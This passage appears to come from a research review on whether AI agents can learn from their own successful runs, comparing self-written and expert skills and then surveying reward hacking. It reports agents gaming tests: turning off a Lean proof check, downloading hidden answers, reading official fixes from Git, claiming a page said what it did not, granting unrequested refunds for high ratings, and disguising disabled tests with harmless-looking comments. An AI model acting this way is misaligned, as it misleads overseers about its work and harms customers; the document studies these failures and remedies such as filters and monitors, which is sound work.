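The average hides that MUSE's own skills beat the experts' on tasks it could often do already, while only the experts' skills helped on tasks where it had essentially always failed. MUSE produced skills for 47 of the 75 tasks. On those it scored 74.9% without skills, 81.2% with the experts' skills and 85.2% with its own. On the other 28, it scored about 24% with the experts' skills. The published averages imply that it scored essentially nothing on these without skills, so it had no successes there to learn from. Methods that train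 a model's weights on its successes have the same limit.

Even the result on the 47 tasks may overstate what MUSE learned, because Lin and colleagues tested each skill on the task it came from, where a skill can succeed by recording the answer. In SkillsBench, at least one self-written skill did this by listing the page elements that the test would check. The agent passed every time with that skill and never with the expert's, which contained only general guidance. The skills from MUSE also helped a different agent, Hermes, more than the experts' skills did (82.8% against 64.3%), but Hermes attempted the same tasks, so recorded answers would have helped it too.

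### Lessons for new versions of a task

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a skill learned on one version of a task works on others. It has 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from SkillsBench, and 100 versions in total, made by changing the data, the numbers or the wording. Six models each wrote skills from one version of every task, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted all the versions. It passed 10.2% without a skill and 74.5% with skills written by people.

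The researchers compared four ways of writing skills:

| Method | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Write the skill once, with no attempt | 30.4% |
| Attempt the task, review the run, revise the skill | 31.1% |
| After each failure, ask a teacher who has the human skill | 27.5% |
| Follow a structured procedure for writing skills | 27.3% |

The best single combination of model and method reached 38.8%, a gain less than half as large as the one from human skills.

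The learned skills fell short because they left too much out. A judge model found only about 40% of the experts' key points in them. The learned skills were also almost all plain instructions, while a third of the human skills included scripts that the agent could run. Overfitting (learning details that apply only to the practice version) doesn't explain the shortfall, because agents did about as well on the new versions as on the original.

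The gap is large partly because Zhong and colleagues kept a task only if an agent without a skill failed at least half the time and an agent with the human skill succeeded at least once on every version. This rule excluded tasks where the expert's advice was useless, but not tasks where the learned advice was useless.

The second method in the table also isn't really learning from success. The agent reviewed its run without outside feedback, so it could mistake a failure for a success. When Zhong and colleagues extended this method to four rounds on office tasks, accuracy rose briefly after the first revision and then fell sharply.

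### Feedback from tests

*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to the experts without showing its agent any of the benchmark's test results. The agent searches documentation, code and papers and writes a skill from what it finds. It also looks for checkable facts, such as the number of rows in a public dataset, and a separate session turns these into tests. The agent then revises the skill up to three times to pass the tests. The searches leave out the benchmark's name so that the agent doesn't find the answers.

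On SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 25.5% without skills, 43.6% with OpenSkill's skills and 44.5% with human-written ones. GPT-5.2 scored 25.0%, 42.1% and 44.8%. These are averages, and the results varied widely between fields. On health tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 27.9% with OpenSkill's skills and 90.0% with the human-written ones, but on software tasks it scored higher with OpenSkill's, at 49.1% compared with 42.5%.

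The agent's own tests predicted the real results poorly. They agreed with the real results 60.7% of the time, while predicting failure every time would have been right 51.2% of the time. Of the runs that passed the agent's tests, 43% scored zero on the real ones. Most of the knowledge in these skills presumably came from the documents, which people wrote. OpenSkill is therefore good evidence that an agent can find expert knowledge without a designer's help, but it provides little evidence about whether learning from success can replace that knowledge.

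*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that a learned skill beat the experts' on average. The optimiser is an agent that studies runs made with the current skill, works out why some failed, and writes one or two new versions. It tests these on automatically scored tasks, and a separate reviewer rejects any version that the agent never opened. The process stops after at most four new versions. The optimiser's instructions are also a skill, which it improved in the same way beforehand.

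Agents using GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks passed 60.7% of the time with the optimised skills, 56.4% with skills written by experts and 45.5% with no skills. When the optimiser's instructions had not been improved beforehand, its skills gave a pass rate of 55.9%. The optimised skills also led by 5.3 points with another model and by 3.6 points in other agent software.

That lead depends heavily on a few tasks. Agents attempted each of the 83 tasks five times, so 4.3 points is 18 extra passes in 415 runs. The five mathematics tasks account for 13 of those 18 passes, and on the other 78 tasks the lead is only 1.3 points. The experts' skills did better in three of the eight fields, including cybersecurity, where agents passed 68.6% of the time with them and 51.4% with the optimised skills.

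The comparison was also uneven because the optimiser used scores from repeated attempts, while the experts wrote their skills without seeing how these agents would fail. Tao and colleagues optimised the skills on a dataset released with an earlier method, SkillEvolver, so the result depends partly on how closely that dataset resembles the test tasks. They also counted any positive score as a pass, so a partly correct answer could pass.

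### Why the results differ

The studies are easier to compare if each learned skill's gain is expressed as a share of the experts' gain:

$$c = \frac{L - N}{E - N}$$

Here $N$ is the score without skills, $L$ the score with learned or self-written skills, and $E$ the score with experts' skills. If $c$ is 100%, the agent's own skills helped as much as the experts' did. If $c$ is negative, the agent's own skills lowered the score.

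| Study and model | What the agent had to learn from | No skill | Agent's skill | Experts' skill | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | The task and its files | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% | −57% |
| Zhong and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One attempt without a score | 10.2% | 31.1% | 74.5% | 33% |
| Lin and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | An attempt at the same task | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% | 51% |
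| Yan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | Public documents and its own tests | 25.5% | 43.6% | 44.5% | 95% |
| Tao and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna | Repeated attempts with scores | 45.5% | 60.7% | 56.4% | 139% |

Agents tended to do better when they had more outside information, whether from scores or documents. Model strength alone is a less plausible explanation, because GPT-5.5 appears in both the first and third rows. In SkillLearnBench, stronger models didn't reliably write better skills either.

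How well learned skills compare with human ones also depends on the tasks. Lin and colleagues also ran MUSE on SkillLearnBench, where it scored 43% without skills, 48% with its own skills and 72% with human ones. Its own skills therefore produced only 17% of the gain that human skills did, compared with 51% on SkillsBench with the same model and method. A benchmark that selects tasks for the usefulness of human skills will tend to make learned skills look worse.

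### Revising what the experts wrote

If the third view is right, the best skill should be an expert's draft corrected using runs. None of these studies includes such a skill in its main comparisons. Tao and colleagues, for example, started their optimiser from a template that named the task but gave no advice.

In SkillsBench, the experts' skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without the skills and found that some skills prescribed a heavy procedure where a simple one would do, or replaced a better approach the agent would have taken on its own. The advice was often sound but didn't include the conditions under which it applied, and comparing runs could supply them.

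Tao and colleagues' results suggest that designers could reach a pass rate of about 65% by using whichever skill did better in each field, the experts' or the optimised one, compared with 60.7% for the optimised skills alone. That estimate is generous because it relies on choosing the better skill after seeing the results. It also assumes that designers choose between the two skills without editing them. An edited skill might do better than either, or it might lose what made the expert's version work.

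The closest thing to a test is in SkillLearnBench, where a teacher with access to the human-written skill gave hints without revealing it. On office tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the skills, accuracy rose steadily over four rounds. But across all tasks and models, agents taught this way averaged 27.5%, no better than agents that wrote a skill in one go. Their skills contained slightly more of the experts' key points, yet the agent attempting the tasks used these skills least often.

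### What a pass leaves out

All these comparisons measure whether the agent completed a task. For the shop, that would cover the know-how in its rules, such as where to look up an order, but not the rule about legal threats, which doesn't help the agent complete tasks. An agent could match the experts on every test in SkillsBench and still drop such a rule.

Zhong and colleagues had a judge model rate the safety of each skill's text, for risks such as exposing private data or damaging a system. The learned skills averaged between 92.5 and 94.6 out of 100, and the human-written ones averaged 92.0. These scores are mildly reassuring about general hazards, but they don't show whether an agent following the skill would respect a particular designer's purposes. For example, the meeting facilitator's learned playbook contained nothing hazardous but lacked the experts' rule about whole dollars.

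### A fairer contest

To settle the question, researchers would have to give experts and agents the same opportunities to learn. They could choose tasks without first checking whether skills help, make several versions of each, and keep some versions hidden for the final test. An expert would write a skill for every task before any agent attempted it. Agents would then work on the practice versions, with scores, and the researchers would compare six conditions on the hidden versions:

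- no skill;
- unrelated text as long as the expert's skill;
- the expert's skill as first written;
- the expert's skill after the expert has read the practice runs and revised it;
- a skill that an agent wrote from the successful practice runs alone;
- the expert's skill after an agent has revised it using the same runs.

This would take more tasks than current benchmarks have. If the difference between two skills varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers would need about 280 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points.

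Before the practice began, each expert would also list what the skill is meant to protect, including things the score ignores. For example, a bookkeeping agent might have to leave the client's original figures unchanged. Reviewers who didn't know which skill an agent had used would check its runs against that list, and the agents would never learn from those checks.

The fairest comparison would be between the expert's revised skill and the one an agent wrote from successful runs, since the expert and the agent would have seen the same runs. If the agent's skill did as well on the hidden versions and on the expert's list, designers could reasonably stop writing such skills by hand. If it matched the expert's only on the hidden versions, designers could let agents learn the procedures but would still have to write the protections themselves. The last condition would show whether an agent can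 correct an expert's procedure without deleting those protections.

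## Does a high score show that behaviour is good?

The comparisons between learned and expert-written skills all counted a pass as success. Imitation relies on the same assumption when it copies the highest-scoring runs. But a run can score well because the score measures the wrong thing, the agent exploited the test or got lucky, or another agent in its team did the work.

In run 2 of the shop's log, the unrequested refund, the agent earned its five stars without manipulating the rating, but the score measured the wrong thing. Automated tests have similar flaws. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed a list of artworks from a web page. The page it fetched contained only an introduction, but the agent claimed that the article stated the answer directly and received full credit.

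An agent exploits a test when it interferes with the checking or gets the hidden answers. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. One agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. It submitted an invalid proof with a setting that turned off the check, and got full marks. Another agent had to work out which telecom records belonged together. It found a public copy of the task online, downloaded the hidden answers and submitted them in the required format. A third agent solved the telecom task honestly and got the same score, so a filter based on that score would keep both runs.

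Luck matters most when an agent gets many attempts and someone keeps the best. Suppose an agent guesses every answer on a test of 20 yes-or-no questions. One set of guesses has a 6% chance of getting 14 or more right, but the best of 50 separate sets has a 95% chance. The next agent would learn nothing from copying that best set, because its score came from luck.

The best results can even be the worst ones to copy. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which exceptional success can be a sign of lower merit, because it tends to come from exceptional circumstances where early luck leads to more success and can outweigh merit. This could happen in the shop if customers saw an agent's average rating before giving their own, because a few generous early ratings would then raise the later ones.

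Suppose the shop tries out many agents. Half are steady, and their scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 5. The other half depend on early luck, and their scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 15. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 75% of the agents that score between 80 and 90 are steady, but 97% of those that score above 95 depend on early luck. A shop that copied only its top scorer would probably pick an agent that is worse on average. Watching that agent for longer might not reveal the mistake, because its early luck would keep improving its later results. The shop would have to restart the agent with customers who hadn't seen its ratings.

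### Who earned the team's score?

When several agents share a score, a filter that keeps successful runs also keeps the behaviour of team members who contributed nothing or got in the way. Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues (2024), in *Select to Perfect*, address this with a measure called the Exchange Value. It is the expected change in a team's score when the agent replaces a randomly chosen member. For teams of a fixed size, it equals

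$$EV_i = \bar{v}_{\text{with } i} - \bar{v}_{\text{without } i}$$

where the two terms are the average scores of all possible teams that include agent $i$ and of all those that don't.

Suppose four agents, A to D, work in pairs. A and B together score 90, A and C 80, A and D 70, B and C 60, B and D 50, and C and D 40.

| Agent | Average score with the agent | Average score without it | Exchange Value |
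|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | 50.0 | +30.0 |
| B | 66.7 | 63.3 | +3.3 |
| C | 60.0 | 70.0 | −10.0 |
| D | 53.3 | 76.7 | −23.3 |

Filtering out pairs that score below 70 leaves the three pairs that include A. The clone then learns from D as often as from B, although D lowers the score of every team it joins. If designers instead imitate only agents with a positive Exchange Value, the clone learns only from A and B, including from what B did in low-scoring pairs. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that this approach outperformed both plain behavioural cloning and filtering by team score in tests that included team battles in StarCraft.

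Economists have long used a similar measure, the Shapley value, which is based on how much a group's score rises when a member joins. Calculating it requires scores for groups of different sizes, which many records don't contain. A football team, for example, never fields 12 players. The Exchange Value compares only teams of the same size, but it still requires records of agents in many different combinations. Where the records are too sparse for that, Franzmeyer and colleagues cluster similar agents and estimate a value for each cluster.

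This solves only the problem of credit within a team. If agent A pleases customers by refunding everybody, it will have the highest Exchange Value when teams are scored by star ratings, and the clone will learn to refund everybody too.

### How imitation multiplies a shortcut

A harmful shortcut that is rare at first can still become an agent's main behaviour. Suppose the refund agent takes the shortcut in 5% of its runs, and those runs succeed 95% of the time, while honest runs succeed 30% of the time. The shop trains the agent by expert iteration, copying only the successful runs in each round.

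Let $q_k$ be the shortcut's share of runs after $k$ rounds of training, $a$ its success rate and $b$ the success rate of honest runs. Out of all runs, a fraction $q_k a$ are successful shortcuts and a fraction $(1-q_k)b$ are honest successes. If the trained agent uses the shortcut as often as it appears in its training data, the new odds are

$$\frac{q_{k+1}}{1-q_{k+1}} = \frac{q_k}{1-q_k} \cdot \frac{a}{b}$$

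The odds start at 5 to 95, or 0.053, and each round multiplies them by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.17.

| Rounds of training | Odds of a shortcut | Shortcut's share of runs | All successes | Honest successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5% | 33% | 29% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 14% | 39% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 35% | 52% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.67 | 63% | 71% | 11% |

The last two columns are percentages of all runs. The share of customers who get honest, successful help falls by more than half, even though the training appears to work well because the success rate more than doubles.

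The calculation assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same, that each round trains only on the latest successes, and that both success rates stay fixed. The last assumption is the least realistic, because training should also improve honest work. If honest runs succeeded 60% of the time after the first round and 90% after the second, the shortcut's share would rise from 14% to 21% and then 22%. That is much less alarming, but the share would still not shrink, because the shortcut would succeed more often than honest work.

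Real shortcuts may also offer a smaller advantage. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) examined how one of its models solved programming tasks in its training data. The model retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of runs, and 72.3% of those runs passed, compared with 60.0% of all runs. Applied to these figures, the same formula predicts that the shortcut would appear in 5.2% of runs after one round, 7.5% after three, and half after 16.

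Some attempts to cheat seem to make success less likely. The model tampered with the evaluation software in 8.3% of runs, but only 41.5% of those runs passed, so one round of imitating successes would reduce tampering to 5.7%. The model may have tampered mostly on tasks it couldn't solve anyway, in which case tampering did not lower the pass rate. Imitating successes therefore makes shortcuts that rarely work less common, but it also spreads the ones that do work.

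The Qwen Team saw a pattern like the one in the table when it trained a model by reinforcement learning. The pass rate stayed high, but late in training the share of tasks the model solved without a known shortcut fell sharply.

### Memories of harmful successes

An agent that learns from written records can pick up a shortcut without any training. Shao and colleagues tested whether models copy past actions that scored well but did harm.

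The researchers prepared 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave a model a new request and six past experiences, three successes and three failures. The prompt for the customer-service cases defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and listed how often each available action had achieved it. They tested seven models, and a language model and a person judged the replies.

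In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took actions that had scored well but harmed the user or the business. No model did so without the memories. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered a user who had been shot only reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of harmful actions and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, so general ability doesn't seem to have protected the models.

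Shao and colleagues wrote the memories for this test by hand, so the result shows that models will follow a misleading record of success, but not how often an agent would build one by itself. The prompt also told the model what counted as success, which probably encouraged it to treat the score as its goal. A shop that shows its agent a log of star ratings would do much the same.

In a second test, the researchers let the memories accumulate for 100 rounds. One copy of Qwen2.5-72B played customers with problems or questions, and another played the service agent. An evaluator rated each reply, and the rating went into the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave the agent ten test requests. Its behaviour stayed stable at first, then suddenly became much worse at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received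 a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

This differs from the arithmetic, where the shortcut spreads steadily over several rounds. A written memory can influence every later conversation as soon as the agent saves it. But the result comes from a single simulation with ten test requests at a time, so it is weak evidence of how often such a collapse would happen. The evaluator's instructions printed in the paper also don't fit a customer-service simulation, because they call for a high rating only if a sales agent lies about a drone. If the researchers used those instructions here, the ratings were a much worse guide than a real customer's would be.

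The instruction to treat memories as reference only, which had partly restored refusals, also partly helped here. In the hand-written cases, it cut the average rate of harmful actions from 71.8% to 51.4%.

### How often are high scores unearned?

Several studies from 2026 measured how often agents get high scores by cheating. Their figures range from 0% to more than 80%, partly because the researchers chose tasks and runs differently.

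In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut in each of three invented machine-learning tasks. In one, the agent had to predict a number for each row of a table. Many rows came from the same source, such as a device, and each source added its own fixed amount to the number. An agent could score well by looking up the average for a device it had already seen. The researchers then tested its solution on hidden data from new devices, where that average was useless. In another task, the test rows had near-copies in the training data. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could beat 50%.

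Two judge models classed 57.1% of about 1,260 runs by seven agents as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% when devices repeated, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips. Across agents, it ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's low figure is partly misleading, because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of their runs that both judges classed as hacking.

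Half of the runs used a prompt that asked only for the best public score. Looking up a device's average is ordinary practice if the same devices will appear again, so calling it cheating in those runs seems harsh. The rate in the other half is more informative, because it was still 54.0% even though the prompt warned against this kind of shortcut. The warning's effect varied by model, with GPT-5.4's rate falling from 62.2% to 37.8% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rising from 51.1% to 59.4%. Every task contained bait, so the study measures how often agents take a shortcut when one is available. Ordinary tasks may offer one less often.

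Zheng and colleagues report an even higher rate of reward hacking, 69% (314 of 456 runs). But they selected those 456 from more than 31,000 public runs to study how exploits work, and they included some exploits that researchers had deliberately provoked. The 314 are only about 1% of the larger pool, and nobody checked most of the rest. In some of the 314, the agent also gained nothing by cheating. The sample therefore can't show how common unearned scores are, even for SkillsBench, which supplied 55 of the runs and many of the comparisons between learned and expert-written skills.

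In the sample, the typical first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through the run, and the typical first success came at 76%. Agents usually did real work before they turned to a shortcut, so a run that succeeded by cheating may still contain many good steps.

Luo and colleagues come closest to measuring what share of successes are unearned, because they examined only passing runs, 3,810 of them from past evaluations on five benchmarks. Language models read each run, and a second judge challenged the first one's decision. A run counted as a violation only if it showed what the agent exploited, that the agent did so knowingly, and that the exploit was relevant to its score. They put passes that were merely wrong or incomplete in a separate category.

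The rates below are shares of passed tasks, and the models in each row run from older to newer:

| Benchmark and developer | Older model | Middle model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 1% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 13% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

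In SWE-Bench Pro, agents fix problems in real software projects. Most of the violations involved Git, the system that stores a project's past versions, because some copies of the projects still contained the official fix. Violations fell sharply in the newest models. These models may be less inclined to look for the fix, or they may have been unable to reach it, since Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the internet and to project histories.

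The counting method also affects these rates. A task counts as a violation if any passing attempt broke the rules, so if a model cheated in a fifth of its passes, about 49% of tasks with three passes each would count as violations. A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it instead, which removes the task from the comparison. Such removals explain only a little of Fable 5.1's improvement, because Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

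The shop can't work out from these numbers how often its own agent's high scores are unearned. That rate can change completely from one model or test to the next, so a shop that checked last year's agent would have to check again after switching models.

### Do better tests solve the problem?

People who want agents to learn from success can reply that these are failures of scoring, and that better tests would fix them. The arithmetic partly supports this, because even a test that misses some shortcuts is enough if it makes them succeed less often than honest work. If a better test cut the success rate of the refund agent's shortcut from 95% to 15%, each round of training would halve the shortcut's odds, and its share would fall from 5% to less than 1% in three rounds.

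Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, directly tested the effect of a better check. Models had to find a rule that explained which trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead. A checker that tests only whether the named trains go the right way accepts such a list. A stricter checker renames the trains first, so a real rule still works but the list fails. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, one with each checker. The copy trained with the weak checker increasingly relied on lists, while the other hardly ever did. This is strong evidence that closing a gap in a test can prevent a shortcut, but it comes from a small world where the researchers knew exactly what a good answer looked like.

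Better checks have also helped with real software. When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages using a judge that looked only at the code and screenshots, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. A judge that clicked through the running page prevented this and led to better pages. For general programming tasks, the team added a monitor that penalised runs for actions such as looking up the original fix. Averaged over three benchmarks, passes that involved a known shortcut fell from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%, and clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But the team used the same monitor to identify clean passes, so a pass that relied on a shortcut the monitor missed would have counted as clean.

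Designers can close some gaps without judging the agent's behaviour. Zheng and colleagues estimate that, for four of the seven weaknesses they studied, running the test in a separate environment that the agent couldn't reach would have blocked the exploit in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. It would not have fixed tests that treat an error as a pass or check the wrong thing.

Hard tasks need much better tests than easy ones. Suppose a test catches 95% of shortcuts, but honest attempts succeed only 1% of the time. A shortcut still succeeds five times as often as an honest attempt, and shortcuts grow from 5% to 87% of attempts in three rounds of imitation. Helff and colleagues found a similar pattern in models already in use. Of the 498 shortcuts they counted, 458 came from the harder half of the problems. GPT-5-mini used none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

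Repairs to a test can also miss another route to the same answer. In one task, Luo and colleagues blocked the Git command that an agent had used to find protected material. This stopped the old exploit, but a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the system, and one of seven new attempts read it. After they removed the copy, no later attempt reached the material. In another task, three models had all passed by downloading an existing description of a robot arm. After the researchers cut off internet access, only one of nine attempts passed. The repair made a pass more meaningful, but it left very few successful attempts to imitate.

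The Qwen Team had to keep updating its monitor as its model found new shortcuts, and concluded that no fixed score stays reliable as a model improves. Its experiments cover too few tasks and models to establish that in general, but they do show that somebody has to maintain a test for as long as the agent keeps learning from it.

Many services have no test score to improve and can only go by how customers respond. The Qwen Team examined more than half a million exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' replies expressed no clear judgement, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. People who get what they want usually move on to the next request, so a filter that keeps only praised work would miss most good work.

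The shop could improve its scoring by deducting stars whenever the agent gives a refund that nobody requested. That would stop the agent from learning the shortcut in run 2. But the shop can make this change only because somebody there already knows that such refunds are wrong. The change moves the designer's rule from the prompt into the score, and the rule still has to cover discount codes and whatever else the agent tries.

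## Can bad successes be filtered out before they are copied?

A shop that can't write a perfect score might still remove the runs in which its agent cheated and have the agent imitate the rest. The filter has to catch almost all of the cheating. In the earlier example, shortcuts made up 5% of the refund agent's runs but 14% of its successes. If a filter removed 90% of those successful shortcuts and no honest runs, 1.6% of the remaining training runs would still be shortcuts.

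### What a filter can inspect

The simplest filter rechecks the result with a better test than the one that produced the score. The shop could look up whether each customer was entitled to a refund and drop the runs in which the agent gave a refund that wasn't owed. This catches a wrong result however the agent reached it, but somebody has to know the right result. It also misses an agent that reached the right result by cheating, for example by copying a hidden answer.

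A filter can instead check for suspicious actions, such as a refund that no one asked for or an edit to a test file. It doesn't need the right answer, but it catches only the kinds of cheating its designers thought of. For example, a ban on changing flights would not have flagged Claude Opus 4.5's cabin upgrade.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can search that reasoning for bad intentions. This may expose a plan that the actions don't reveal, but it fails if the agent never mentions the shortcut or if it describes the shortcut as harmless. In one experiment, a small Qwen model that had learned to disable its tests often added comments that made the code look harmless.

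*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) filters runs indirectly, by examining how training on each one would change the model's weights. On maths problems with a loophole, a model trained without a filter got only 5.7% right without using the loophole, compared with 48.4% for a model trained on problems that had none. Removing the runs the filter flagged improved accuracy.

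### Removing every cheating run

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that filtering can work. The models had to reach a target number by combining a few given numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each once. A model received one file for its answer and another containing the test, and returned both, so it could cheat by rewriting the test so that anything passed or by changing the puzzle to an easier one. The score depended only on whether the returned test passed, but the researchers could also check whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

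They first collected about 16,000 runs from OpenAI's o4-mini. Nobody had encouraged it to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. They kept the 15,599 runs that passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2%, were cheats. They trained other models to imitate the runs they had kept, then trained those models further by reinforcement learning on the test score.

Without the imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them, but after imitating o4-mini's runs it went on to cheat on 96% of puzzles. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating run from the imitation data and repeated the training, the model's cheating stayed near zero. It also solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

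The problem would have been easy to miss, because the models still almost never cheated right after imitation. Cheating became dominant only during reinforcement learning, in many cases within 100 training steps. The models also seem to have learned a particular method from the few bad runs. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always cheated by rewriting the test, while a smaller model that had discovered cheating by itself always changed the puzzle's target.

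The researchers also varied the share of cheating runs in sets of 2,000 and measured how often three small models cheated after reinforcement learning:

| Cheating runs in the set | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 19% | about 40% | about 80% |
| 10% or 20% | 45% to 52% | 45% to 52% | about 80% |

A partial filter would therefore have helped the two Qwen models but only delayed the problem in the Llama model. A larger, 8-billion-parameter Llama model hardly ever cheated even after imitating the unfiltered runs, so models differ greatly in how easily they learn to cheat.

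Khalifa and colleagues tested complete removal of cheats on only one model, and that model learned to cheat only from runs it hadn't produced itself. Clean data might not have stopped the two models that learned to cheat on their own. The researchers could also identify every cheat exactly because a program can check the arithmetic, whereas the shop has no such program for refunds.

### Honest answers from a prompt that encouraged cheating

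A 2025 experiment shows that removing every cheating result may not be enough. Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to write a special case for the wrong test. The researchers instructed it to do this if necessary and said it would not be rewarded otherwise. It cheated in 28% of its answers.

The researchers then built a training set containing only honest answers. They generated ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and used a language model to find any remaining cheats. The set had only 146 runs, so they could also check it by hand, and they removed two or three cheats that the language model had missed.

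Finally, they trained GPT-4o-mini on these honest runs without the prompt that had encouraged cheating. It then cheated significantly more than before on new problems from the same collection. When they kept the prompt during training, cheating fell.

The researchers attribute this to the model copying the reasoning along with the answers. The reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the honest runs, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one run, the model had to write a function that returns the largest of three numbers. It planned to return the first number in some cases to satisfy the faulty test, but then wrote a correct function.

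Behavioural cloning treats such a run as two things to copy. If $c$ is the reasoning, $y$ the answer and $h$ everything the model saw beforehand, then

$$\log \pi(c, y \mid h) = \log \pi(c \mid h) + \log \pi(y \mid h, c)$$

The filter checks only $y$, but training raises both terms. Suppose a model thinks about gaming the tests in 10% of its answers, and cheats in 30% of those and 2% of the rest. Its overall cheating rate is 4.8%. If training makes it think about gaming the tests in half of its answers but cuts cheating in those to 20%, and the 2% rate stays the same, the overall rate rises to 11%.

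The same arithmetic can give the opposite result for a model that already thinks about gaming the tests most of the time, because training then mainly teaches it to answer honestly after such thoughts. This fits the results when the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's runs. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often from the start. Still, every model cheated more after this training than after training on the same runs with the encouraging prompt left in.

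Readers objected that some cheats might have slipped through the filter, but the researchers had seen the same effect in a multiple-choice version, where they could identify cheating without a judge. Another reader suggested that the filter might have removed the problems on which cheating was most natural, leaving those where thinking about cheating did not lead to it. Generating ten answers per problem makes this less likely, because most problems would yield at least one honest answer.

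A more serious gap is that nobody had trained a model on the answers without the reasoning. If cheating still rose after such training, the researchers' explanation would be wrong or incomplete. They agreed this test would be valuable. They also don't believe the effect explains why today's leading models cheat.

Critics also questioned the most striking comparison, in which training on honest runs led to nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on cheating runs. The ordinary training kept the prompt that encouraged cheating, so it may have taught the model to cheat mainly when told to. That objection seems right. When the researchers removed the prompt from both, training on the cheating runs led to more cheating, so filtering did reduce the damage.

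A follow-up method called recontextualization swaps the prompts in the opposite direction. As *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model produces runs under its normal prompt, then trains on them under a prompt that encourages cheating. The aim is for the model to associate cheating with that prompt, so that it doesn't become more inclined to cheat without it.

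### Why the two results differ

The most likely reason is how the runs were generated. In Countdown-Code, o4-mini worked under an ordinary prompt and cheated when it was stuck, so most of its honest runs probably had little to do with cheating. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, every run came from a model told to pass the tests no matter what, and the honest runs still carried traces of that instruction.

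The shop could make the same mistake. Suppose it tells the agent to get five stars whatever it takes, deletes every run with an unrequested refund, and trains the agent on the rest under its normal prompt. In one of the remaining runs, the agent might consider using a refund to buy the customer's goodwill, then decide to trace the parcel instead. That run ends well, but training on it also teaches the agent to consider buying goodwill.

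Both experiments trained on reasoning as well as answers, so the presence of reasoning can't explain the difference. Its content probably matters more. Countdown-Code used only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, which may have left out some of the model's doubtful ideas.

The starting model matters too, as the GPT-4.1 results show, but a shop can't judge the risk only from how often its agent cheats now. *SimHack* (2026), a study of programming tasks, reports that the initial rate doesn't reliably predict when cheating will take over during reinforcement learning. The later training also affects when this happens, and some individual problems are especially likely to spread cheating.

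### Filters and penalties

During reinforcement learning, designers can also lower the score of a run in which they catch the agent cheating. This penalty teaches the agent to avoid what it did, whereas filtering out the run only stops the agent from learning from it.

In Countdown-Code, a clean training set worked best, but penalties also cut cheating to below 20% while honest performance kept improving. Adding instructions not to tamper with the tests suppressed cheating faster. The stricter version also reduced honest solutions to zero, so an agent with a low cheating rate may no longer be solving the task.

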